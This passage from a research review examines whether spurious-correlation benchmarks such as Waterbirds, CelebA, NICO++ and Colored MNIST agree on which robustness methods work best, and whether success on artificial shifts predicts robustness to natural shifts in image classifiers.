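The same caution applies to the recommendation in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) to select models by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no group labels. The paper compared ways of deciding when to stop training, using six datasets that did not include Waterbirds. Relative to an oracle, stopping at the best worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average, while stopping at the best overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points.

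Worst-class accuracy protects against neglect of a rare class, such as the sick patients in a medical dataset, but not against a background that matches both classes equally well, as the second row of the table shows. On CelebA's celebrity photographs, using it still lowered the result by 5.0 points.

Their Waterbirds results without group labels also vary widely, from 69.1% for ERM and 71.2% for JTT to 89.0% for last-layer retraining (DFR). Much of DFR's lead probably comes from the validation images it normally retrains on, because sampling the two classes equally from that set also balances the backgrounds within each class.

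Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods using little data and very strong spurious correlations that were also present in the validation data, conditions they would expect in a field such as medical diagnosis. With so few validation examples that broke the correlations, they found model selection and tuning unreliable, even for methods designed to correct the problem. A developer can avoid this by collecting a few hundred pictures of ducks on land, but has no reason to do so without first suspecting that the model relies on the background.

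## Do the spurious-correlation benchmarks agree about which methods are best?

The benchmarks agree only in part. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared how methods rank on different benchmarks, each consisting of a dataset and the score used to rank methods on it. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of photographs in varied surroundings. The rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, agreed only mildly. A developer choosing a method for a new dataset therefore has to decide which benchmark to trust.

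### How far the rankings differ

That comparison uses scores from SubpopBench, the testbed Yang and colleagues built for *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, trying 16 random combinations of settings for each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some methods when group labels were available. LISA trains on blended images, and CRT retrains the last layer on balanced data.

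| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 37.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 91.0% | 90.4% | 23.7% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.5% | 42.7% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 41.9% |
| MMD | 83.9% | 24.4% | 40.7% |
| CRT | 79.7% | 87.2% | 43.3% |
| CRT with weights | 78.4% | 87.2% | 23.3% |

Across 19 methods, published Waterbirds scores have a correlation of about −0.15 with NICO++ scores and about 0.38 with CelebA scores. Each figure depends heavily on one method. Removing DFR raises the NICO++ correlation to +0.18, and removing MMD raises the CelebA correlation to 0.70. So most methods that do well on Waterbirds also do well on CelebA, but a Waterbirds score is a poor guide to performance on NICO++.

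One reason is that NICO++ tests methods on some groups that are missing from the training set. It has 60 classes of object and six kinds of surroundings, such as grass, rock and water. Yang and colleagues removed every combination with fewer than 75 pictures from the training set and used it only for validation and testing. Giving rare groups more weight cannot help a group with no training pictures. Yang and colleagues do not class NICO++ as a spurious-correlation dataset. In their experiments, balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by about 8 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations, but lowered it slightly on datasets whose test pictures showed unseen conditions. DFR likewise fell behind ERM on Waterbirds once Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 exceptions from the training set.

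DFR probably has another handicap on NICO++, because it retrains the last layer on validation images and the dataset has at most 25 for each combination of object and surroundings. Its average accuracy there was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM, so it did worse overall and not only on its worst group. But when Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, including 38.0% on NICO++. The most striking disagreement that Bell and colleagues report therefore disappears in the setting that Yang and colleagues consider more realistic.

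Small differences on NICO++ mean little. Its test set should have 50 pictures for each combination, but two methods scored 33.3% in every run when group labels were unavailable, a score that is impossible with 50 pictures. Some combinations must be smaller, so a few pictures can determine a method's score.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Precision is the share of pictures given a certain label that belong to that class. On CelebA, DFR had a worst-group accuracy of 90.4%, but its precision on the worse of the two classes was only 63.2%. For MMD, the figures were 24.4% and 90.1%. Yang and colleagues found that when one of these measures rises, the other tends to fall, which matters in a field like medical diagnosis, where false alarms also do harm.

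Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ agree better about pretraining. When Yang and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures instead of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 51.2% to 82.7% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 50.0% on NICO++. DFR's lead over ERM on Waterbirds shrank from 29 points to 5, so pretraining data can matter more than the method.

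### Three requirements and a measure of difficulty

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful spurious-correlation benchmark:

1. Ordinary training must fail. They check this by how much an ERM model's accuracy varies between groups.
2. Methods must get different scores. They check this by how much worst-group accuracy varies between methods.
3. Similar benchmarks must agree about the methods, and dissimilar ones must disagree. They call this convergent validity, a term from the theory of measurement.

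To apply the third requirement, they need a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. They use a number $K$, meant to capture how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{RW})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{ERM})}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the pictures and correct labels of the worst test group. $M_{ERM}$ is a model trained with ERM, and $M_{RW}$ is the same kind of model trained with each picture weighted in inverse proportion to its group's size. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land gets about 1.4. $K$ is positive if reweighting raises the probability the model assigns to the correct labels in the worst group, and negative if reweighting lowers it.

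Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32. The published values are too small to be totals over hundreds of pictures, so they are probably averages per picture. If the logarithm is natural, 1.32 means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability the ERM model does, for example 75% instead of 20%.

Bell and colleagues then correlate the methods' scores for each pair of benchmarks and check whether the correlation falls as the difference in $K$ grows. A convergent validity of 0.41 means that the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$. The table gives their results for seven benchmarks. Both spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

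| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR, 87.8% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | Class-balanced loss, 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA, 87.0% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | Reweighting, 90.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA, 71.1% |
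| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT, 78.2% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | – | – | Focal loss, 37.8% |

Waterbirds and Colored MNIST do comparatively well. Waterbirds shares the highest convergent validity with Citybirds, a variant that Bell and colleagues built. Colored MNIST has the largest spread of ERM accuracy between groups of the 11 benchmarks in their study, as expected from its design. The methods' results also differ much more on Colored MNIST than on Waterbirds.

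ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. Models train on ordinary photographs from nine classes and are then tested on pictures of the objects against other backgrounds. The dataset has no background labels, so methods that need groups can use only the nine classes. A model could rely heavily on backgrounds without doing much worse on any one class than on the others. ImageNetBG is therefore a poor way to rank these methods, but its failure does not show that backgrounds are harmless there.

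The requirements have no fixed thresholds. ImageNetBG fails the second one with a spread of 2.2 points between methods, while a dataset of animals and plants passes with a spread of 3.0, which is only slightly larger.

### What K picks up

Mutual information is a simpler measure of a spurious correlation. It depends only on how often each label occurs with each spurious feature, not on whether a model can detect the feature. If random noise covered every background in Waterbirds, a model could no longer use the background to predict the label, but the mutual information between background type and label would stay the same.

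$K$ responds to such changes. It fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds. It rose when they added noise to the birds, which makes the background easier to use relative to the bird, and when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. In the animals-and-plants dataset, the label correlates with the continent where the photograph was taken, but a simple classifier could not identify the continent better than chance, and $K$ was low, as expected, at 0.22. Computing $K$ with a model trained by group DRO instead of the reweighted model gave almost the same values across the datasets, with a correlation of 0.97.

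However, $K$ is better read as a measure of how much reweighting helps the worst group, whatever the reason, because a high $K$ does not always come from a spurious correlation. The X-ray dataset CheXpert has a $K$ of 1.35, slightly above that of Waterbirds. Its supposed spurious features are the patient's race and gender, but in Yang and colleagues' figures these have almost no mutual information with the label. CheXpert does have a rare class, since about nine in ten X-rays carry the same label. Reweighting by group size also gives a rare class more weight, so it can help the worst group even if no feature is misleading.

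This also weakens the test of convergent validity. Many of the 22 methods in the study give rare groups or classes more weight. The same methods will tend to do well on any two datasets where reweighting helps to a similar degree, so benchmarks with similar $K$ will agree to some extent for this reason alone.

### Validity or resemblance?

Bell and colleagues built Citybirds to check the whole approach. They ran the script that builds Waterbirds but replaced water and forest with city streets and farmland, keeping the group sizes the same. Since only the scenery differs, the two datasets should be about equally valid, and they do have the same $K$ and the same convergent validity.

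They still do not put the leading methods in the same order:

| Method | Waterbirds | Citybirds |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| Reweighting | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Balanced sampling | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Group DRO | 84.8% | 89.5% |

LISA ranks first of the four methods on Waterbirds but third on Citybirds, while group DRO rises from fourth to second. The four Waterbirds scores are within about two points of each other, and the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 87% on 642 pictures is 2.6 points, so the order may be largely chance. Since the order changes even on Citybirds, a near-copy of Waterbirds, it can't be expected to hold on other datasets.

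In Bell and colleagues' paper, the best method on Waterbirds is DFR in the opening figure but LISA in the table of results. The figure uses published scores from Yang and colleagues, who selected each model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table appears to come from Bell and colleagues' own runs, which they tuned on validation data.

The change in tuning probably does not explain all of the difference. DFR scored 91.0% in the published results and must have scored below 87.0% in the new runs. When Yang and colleagues tuned on validation data in a separate experiment, DFR still reached 90.2% on Waterbirds. Other scores rose, including group DRO's, which went from 78.6% to 84.8%. Other differences between the two sets of runs, such as the software version or the random choice of settings, may account for the rest. Bell and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

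Agreement between Waterbirds and Citybirds mainly shows that the two datasets are similar. Both use the same kinds of cut-out birds and the same script to sort species, so a flaw in the birds or labels would affect both without reducing their agreement. Including both in the study may also raise the convergent validity of each, because each is then compared with a dataset that has an identical $K$ and similar results.

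CelebA gives better support because nobody pasted its faces onto new backgrounds, and its core and spurious features have nothing to do with birds or scenery. The correlation of 0.70 without MMD therefore suggests that the methods' success on Waterbirds is not just an artifact of its pasted images. But both datasets have two classes, one known spurious feature and at least a few training examples of every group, so their agreement supports conclusions only about problems of that type.

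Bell and colleagues also tested whether $K$ can help a developer choose a method. For each of eight datasets, they found the valid benchmark with the closest $K$ and used the method that did best on it. They compared this with using the method that had the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over only the valid ones (balanced sampling). Choosing by $K$ gave the best or joint best result on five of the eight.

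On average, though, choosing by $K$ beat always using group DRO by only about 0.3 points, and did about 0.5 points worse than always using balanced sampling. The shortfall comes mainly from one dataset of indoor and outdoor cats and dogs, on which the method chosen by $K$ scored 72.3% and balanced sampling scored 80.0%. Bell and colleagues also recommend leaving invalid benchmarks out of the average. That recommendation has somewhat better support, since it improved the result on six of nine datasets.

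### More groups, and clues that take longer to learn

Several newer datasets also have a built-in correlation but lack the simplest features of Waterbirds. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained over 5,000 models to compare eight methods and ERM on five datasets. Two of the datasets were new and belong to the same project as the SpuCo software package.

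SpuCoAnimals resembles Waterbirds but uses unedited photographs. Its ImageNet pictures show landbirds mostly on land, waterbirds mostly on water, small dogs mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. In SpuCoSun, the background is the core feature and an object is the spurious one, reversing the usual roles. For example, pictures of recreational places mostly contain sports equipment added by an image generator. Only 1.5% of the pictures in each class break the pattern.

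The table shows worst-group accuracy for ERM and six of the methods. SPARE estimates the groups from a network's outputs early in training. PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the other pictures.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
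| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Sampling all groups equally | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |

These benchmarks agree fairly well about which methods are weak and which are safe. ERM comes last on all five, and JTT is always among the bottom three. PDE is first on three datasets and within 2.3 points of first place on the other two. But the winner on Waterbirds is again a poor choice elsewhere, since SPARE beats only ERM and JTT on the two SpuCo datasets. (Joshi and colleagues write that equal sampling beats group DRO on every dataset, but in their own results group DRO is slightly ahead on CelebA.)

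SPARE's drop may be related to how quickly a network learns the misleading clue. Joshi and colleagues tested this with two versions of SpuCoSun that differ only in the added objects. In the fast version, the sports equipment is always a golf ball. The slow version uses basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls, which a network takes longer to learn.

Three of the methods (JTT, SPARE, and Creager and colleagues' EIIL) infer the groups. Their worst-group accuracy averaged 64.7% on the fast version and 61.3% on the slow one, compared with 65.0% and 67.7% for the three methods that use group labels. The advantage of having labels therefore grew from 0.3 to 6.4 points. Inferring groups works best if an early model relies almost entirely on the spurious feature. When networks learn that feature more slowly, the early model already uses some of the core feature, and the methods mistake more of the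 exceptions for typical pictures. Networks learn the spurious feature in Waterbirds very early, so results on that dataset probably make these methods look better than they are.

Joshi and colleagues also report that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows with the number of groups. It was at most about 5 points on the two datasets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight groups and 18 with sixteen. They acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

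Part of the increase also comes from measurement noise, because the lowest of several noisy accuracies tends to fall below the true worst-group accuracy. This bias is only about a point for Waterbirds, but it is larger for SpuCoSun, which has more groups and only about 250 test pictures in each. If all sixteen SpuCoSun groups had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 65%.

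### Two clues at once

UrbanCars has two classes and two misleading clues, which together make eight groups. According to Joshi and colleagues, its makers found that worst-group accuracy was poor for a range of methods, and that reducing errors caused by one clue often increased errors caused by the other. Alavi later measured the same effect with a watermark on Waterbirds pictures.

Careful tuning removed much of the problem. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation pictures. This raised scores on UrbanCars by an average of 23 points, and by as much as 37, over the scores the dataset's makers had reported. The choice of settings therefore mattered more than most differences between methods in the table. This tuning required validation pictures labelled for both clues, so a developer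 who knew about only one of them could not get the same gain.

### Correlations between sets of breeds and sets of backgrounds

Lynch and colleagues criticise older benchmarks for being too easy for current methods and for linking each class to a single spurious feature. Their dataset of dog breeds, Spawrious, has three versions with these one-to-one links, at three levels of difficulty, and three many-to-many versions, in which a set of breeds correlates with a set of backgrounds.

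Suppose that bulldogs and dachshunds appear in deserts and jungles during training, while corgis and labradors appear on beaches and in snow. The background then narrows the answer to two breeds, and a network has to use the dog's appearance to choose between them. If the test swaps the two sets of backgrounds, a network that still narrows the choice by background will get every picture wrong, even if it can tell a bulldog from a dachshund perfectly. In Waterbirds, a network can rely on the background without using the bird's appearance, so the dataset does not test this combination of a misleading background and correct animal features.

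Lynch and colleagues generated the pictures with a text-to-image model and filtered out unsuitable ones with a captioning model, which left about 152,000 images. Generating a whole scene avoids the floating birds and mismatched lighting that come from pasting a bird onto a background. It could introduce other flaws, though. For instance, the generator might draw a breed less accurately in places where that breed rarely appears in its training data.

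No method exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version of Spawrious with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. That leaves more room for improvement than Waterbirds does, but a hard benchmark isn't necessarily good for comparing methods. If every method scored about 65%, Spawrious would fail Bell and colleagues' second requirement, and its ranking would be no more informative than the order of the top four methods on Waterbirds.

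## Does success on an artificial shift predict robustness to a natural one?

A developer who reads that a method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may hope that it will also make a chest X-ray model more reliable at a new hospital. This assumes that the method actually reduces reliance on the misleading clue, that it also works on clues nobody built in and perhaps nobody has noticed, and that such clues are a main reason X-ray models fail at new hospitals. On Waterbirds, group DRO and last-layer retraining do well at reducing reliance on the misleading clue, at least with group labels, but the evidence for the other two assumptions is much weaker.

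### Blur, noise and ordinary photographs

The best-known comparison of synthetic and natural shifts is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). It tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, none of which involved built-in spurious correlations. The natural shifts used unedited images. They included ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and in varied scenes. The synthetic shifts were 38 corruptions (such as blur, noise and artificial fog), a restyled version of ImageNet, and adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to make a model fail.

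Accuracy on the shifted images is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because models that are better on ordinary images tend to be better on shifted ones too. In Taori and colleagues' example, one model scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is ahead by a point on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define effective robustness:

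$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on ordinary images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on shifted ones. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that models without robustness training typically reach at the same ordinary accuracy. Suppose such models fall from 80% to 70% and from 90% to 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4.

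Taori and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to 78 standard models. On ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect, and most of the 86 models with robustness training were no better than it predicted. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial examples.

Training on far more data helped most, but only a little. In the best case cited, a network that used an extra 300 million images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

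Effective robustness can also rise without making a model more useful. Models trained to resist adversarial examples were on average 6.7 points above the fitted line on similar-looking video frames. But that training lowered their accuracy overall, and the ResNet-50 versions scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the same network without that training.

Blur and altered brightness were better predictors than most synthetic changes. Models that coped well with them tended to have more effective robustness on the natural dataset shifts. But training on blurred or brightened images did not add much effective robustness, so the correlation among existing models did not hold for models trained this way.

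The results apply to Waterbirds only by analogy. None of these corruptions changes the link between label and background. A blurred photograph of a duck on a lake, for example, still shows a duck on a lake. The collection also contained no models trained with group DRO, because Taori and colleagues knew of none for ImageNet, and no methods that use several training environments.

### Better mixtures of corruptions

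Synthetic tests predict natural robustness better when they cover more kinds of change. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, spatial transformations and colour distortions. They grouped two corruptions together if training on one tended to make a model robust to the other. They then built thousands of small benchmarks from these categories and checked how well each predicted the accuracy that 21 models lost on five natural test sets.

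Benchmarks with six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.72 when they came from all six categories. With three corruptions from every category, the average was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C, an established set of corruptions. Benchmarks dominated by a few categories had lower correlations. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.79 for the balanced benchmarks, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

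That 0.86 looks hard to reconcile with the 0.24 from Taori and colleagues. The two teams tested different models and also measured robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. More accurate models often lose less accuracy under both kinds of shift, which by itself produces a correlation. The 0.75 therefore probably overstates how far robustness itself transfers.

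Colored MNIST and Waterbirds each alter one thing, so by analogy one would expect either of them to be a weak predictor alone.

The gap between synthetic and natural shifts also appears when developers estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) fitted estimators on synthetic shifts and found that most worked on other synthetic shifts but failed on natural ones. The exception was difference of confidences, which compares a model's average confidence on familiar and new images. It cut estimation error by more than 46% on several difficult datasets. *ODP Bench* (2025) later compared nine methods, including this one, and found that most did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

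Difference of confidences would not detect the shift in Colored MNIST. A model that classifies by colour alone has 85% confidence in its prediction for every digit, whether or not the colours still match the labels. Its average confidence would be the same in the test environment as in training, while its accuracy fell from 85% to 10%. Detecting the reversal from the model's outputs would require labels.

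### The same methods on digits and photographs

A closer test of the developer's hope is to run methods designed for spurious correlations on both artificial and natural data. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues did this with ERM and 15 other methods on seven datasets. The table gives test accuracy for five of the methods. RSC trains a network while suppressing the features it currently relies on most. NICO, the forerunner of NICO++, contains animals and vehicles in varied surroundings, and Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals.

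| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 42.6% | 94.7% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 42.0% | 95.0% |
| VREx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | 40.7% | 94.1% |
| Group DRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | 36.8% | 95.2% |
| RSC | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | 43.6% | 94.9% |

IRM beat ERM by 30 points on Colored MNIST when both were tuned on the test environment. Its largest gain on the photographs and tissue images was 1.2 points, on NICO, with a margin of error of about 2 points. VREx shows the same pattern. RSC, which did best on the photographs of animals and vehicles, was slightly worse than ERM on Colored MNIST.

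Across all 16 methods, the published scores on Colored MNIST have a correlation of about −0.07 with those on CelebA and 0.08 with those on NICO, so they did not predict scores on either set of photographs. However, the methods' CelebA scores all lie within 3 points of each other, so there was little difference to predict.

Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 are not a fair test of methods like IRM. Ye and colleagues measured both datasets and found that diversity shift dominates, meaning that the new images mostly look different, and removing unstable clues need not help with that. CelebA and NICO are fairer tests because correlation shift dominates in them, as it does in Colored MNIST. IRM and VREx showed no clear gain on those two either, which is more informative than their results on Terra Incognita and Camelyon17.

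The measurements are approximate. With colour flip rates of 10% in training and 90% in the test, the formula for correlation shift gives exactly 0.8, while the network-based estimate was 0.67. As the two rates converged, the estimate fell steadily to zero, as it should. So the method seems good enough to tell which type of shift dominates, even if its values are too low.

Much the same holds for the photograph collections in DomainBed, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method clearly beat ERM.

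### Why an advantage on digits may not carry over

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, trace part of IRM's advantage to the wrong labels in Colored MNIST. Suppose a network is large enough to memorise every training example that its main rule gets wrong. Let the spurious feature match the true class in a proportion $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and then let someone flip a proportion $\eta$ of the labels at random. A network that uses the core feature has to memorise $n\eta$ examples. A network that uses the spurious feature has to memorise $n[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta]$. The difference is

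$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

A network that relies on the spurious feature must memorise more examples than one that relies on the core feature. For the Waterbirds training set, the difference is 240 pictures when the labels are clean, 192 when 10% are flipped and 120 when 25% are flipped. Label noise therefore reduces the extra memorisation that the shortcut requires. Qiao and Low prove for a linear model that ERM will rely more on the spurious feature if the core feature is more complex by at least this difference multiplied by the average complexity added by memorising an example. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, ERM classified the rare group almost perfectly when the labels were clean and got much worse as noise increased.

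IRM and VREx interfere with the memorising of wrong labels. A strong IRM penalty can reverse the direction of training on an example once the network starts to become confident about it. Qiao and Low trained networks on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise for four times as long as usual. Networks trained with ERM or group DRO severely memorised the wrong labels, but those trained with IRM or VREx did not. IRM can therefore succeed on the dataset by limiting memorisation, as well as by comparing how stable colour and shape are.

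They then tried other datasets with and without added label noise. IRM needs multiple environments, so they split the Waterbirds and CelebA training sets into two environments each, one with twice as many exceptions as the other. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
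| ERM | 81.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.4% |
| VREx | 78.3% | 66.6% | 73.9% | 69.9% |

IRM was worse than ERM in three of the four columns, including both with added noise, where its resistance to noise should have helped most. VREx did best in those two columns. But when Qiao and Low used the four groups as environments instead, ERM beat both IRM and VREx under noise on both datasets. On four DomainBed photograph collections with added label noise, a method that blends training images did best, ERM came close behind, and IRM and VREx rarely matched ERM.

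Qiao and Low describe Waterbirds as a real-world dataset, but it was artificially constructed. The result therefore further weakens the case for Colored MNIST as a predictor of robustness to natural shifts, because IRM's advantage had already disappeared on another artificial shift before anyone tried a natural one.

The environments may have been too similar for IRM to work. The spurious feature matches the label at similar rates in each. Qiao and Low put the difference at under 2 percentage points (the group counts for Waterbirds suggest about 3), compared with 10 in Colored MNIST. In experiments by Choe and colleagues, IRMv1 needed a difference of 5 points to beat chance even on coloured digits. Developers working with natural data can rarely choose how much their environments differ.

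Qiao and Low also suggest that pretrained networks memorise less because they need fewer training steps, and that a natural spurious feature may be hard to learn. Colour is easier to detect than a digit's shape, but a person's gender may be no easier to detect than blond hair. If so, ordinary training is less likely to rely on the spurious feature, and methods that suppress it have less to correct.

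Many environments can also help ERM. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of cases there, networks still did far worse on the reversed environment than on the others, but the gap shrank to a few points when the new environment was mostly reversed too. Photographs collected in many places may already include some in which a clue's usual link to the label is reversed, and ordinary training can then produce a model that relies on that clue less.

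### Hospitals, chest tubes and camera sites

Camelyon17 is a dataset in WILDS, Koh and colleagues' collection of shifts from real applications. The task is to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another. Hospitals stain and collect tissue in slightly different ways, and a model that relies on traces of these differences in the images may lose accuracy at a new hospital.

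Staining can cause errors in two ways. If one training hospital had supplied most of the tumour images, its stain would be a misleading clue, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. If tumours were equally common at every hospital, the stain would not help a model predict the label, and errors at the new hospital would come from the unfamiliar look of the slides. A method's success on Waterbirds would give some reason to expect it to help in the first case, but little reason in the second.

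The closest natural counterpart to Waterbirds is probably the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model trained on these images learned to use the tube as a sign of a collapsed lung. The patients who most need a diagnosis have no tube yet, so they correspond to waterbirds on land, a group that is rare in training but important in use.

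In principle, one could apply methods such as group DRO directly here, treating "collapsed lung without tube" as a group. But someone would first have to suspect that the model relies on the tube, then label whether a tube is present in thousands of images.

Often nobody knows what the clue is, as with the metal token on the X-rays in the first section, and some clues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that methods like IRM and group DRO do not by themselves show which parts of an image a trained model uses, and offers a separate test for that. It also cites growing evidence that gains from these methods do not always hold up under genuine shifts.

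The camera sites in Terra Incognita differ in more than their backgrounds, so a method that only removed a model's reliance on the background might leave other sources of error in place.

### Do natural benchmarks contain the problem?

The evidence so far suggests that success on artificial shifts is a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. However, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most natural benchmarks are unsuitable for testing resistance to spurious correlations.

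On many natural benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on the shifted data, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. This is surprising if spurious correlations do serious harm. A model that relies more on a misleading clue should gain accuracy on data like its training data and lose accuracy on the shifted data, so the models that do best before the shift should often do worse than others after it.

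One explanation is that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues favour another, that the shifted test sets lack a change that would make spurious features harmful. They derive conditions a shift must meet to reveal reliance on these features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the misleading correlation must reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

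Colored MNIST meets this condition by design. Take models that read every digit correctly and follow colour on a proportion $c$ of the images where shape and colour disagree. Their accuracies on new images are

$$\text{training colours: } 75 + 10c \qquad \text{reversed colours: } 75 - 65c$$

in percent. Each point gained on the training colours costs 6.5 points on the reversed ones, so the line slopes steeply downward.

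Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined leading natural benchmarks, including datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. If they are right, ERM's good results on those datasets don't show that invariance methods are useless, because the datasets don't test the problem those methods were designed to solve. Developers would then learn more from a dataset built to reverse the correlation, or from one of the few natural datasets in which an outside event changed it (their example is a pandemic).

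Researchers still build datasets with reversed correlations when they need to know the right answer in advance. In an experiment for *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), one feature always matched the label in the 400 training examples, while a second had a correlation of −0.8 with it. In the test data, that correlation was about +0.6. The experiment tested whether a method for explaining models picks out the features that a model responds to, or only features that accompany its answers in the test data. Natural medical images would not have worked for this test, because nobody could be sure which explanation was correct.

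The argument is incomplete because accuracy on the line also depends on which models researchers compare. Colour-blind models that differ only in how well they read digits score the same on both versions of Colored MNIST, apart from random variation. Plotted together, they would form a straight upward line even though the dataset contains a harmful shift. Waterbirds shows both patterns. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy, while better pretraining can raise worst-group accuracy without lowering the average. An upward line may therefore mean that the models differ mainly in general skill and rely on the clue to a similar extent.

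A benchmark that is unsuitable for studying spurious correlations can still resemble what a developer will face. If most new hospitals and camera sites are like those in the benchmarks, the developer should probably use whichever method scores best there, which is often ERM. Artificially reversing a correlation can show that a method would help if a clue became misleading, but not how often that happens.

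### Images on which better models do worse

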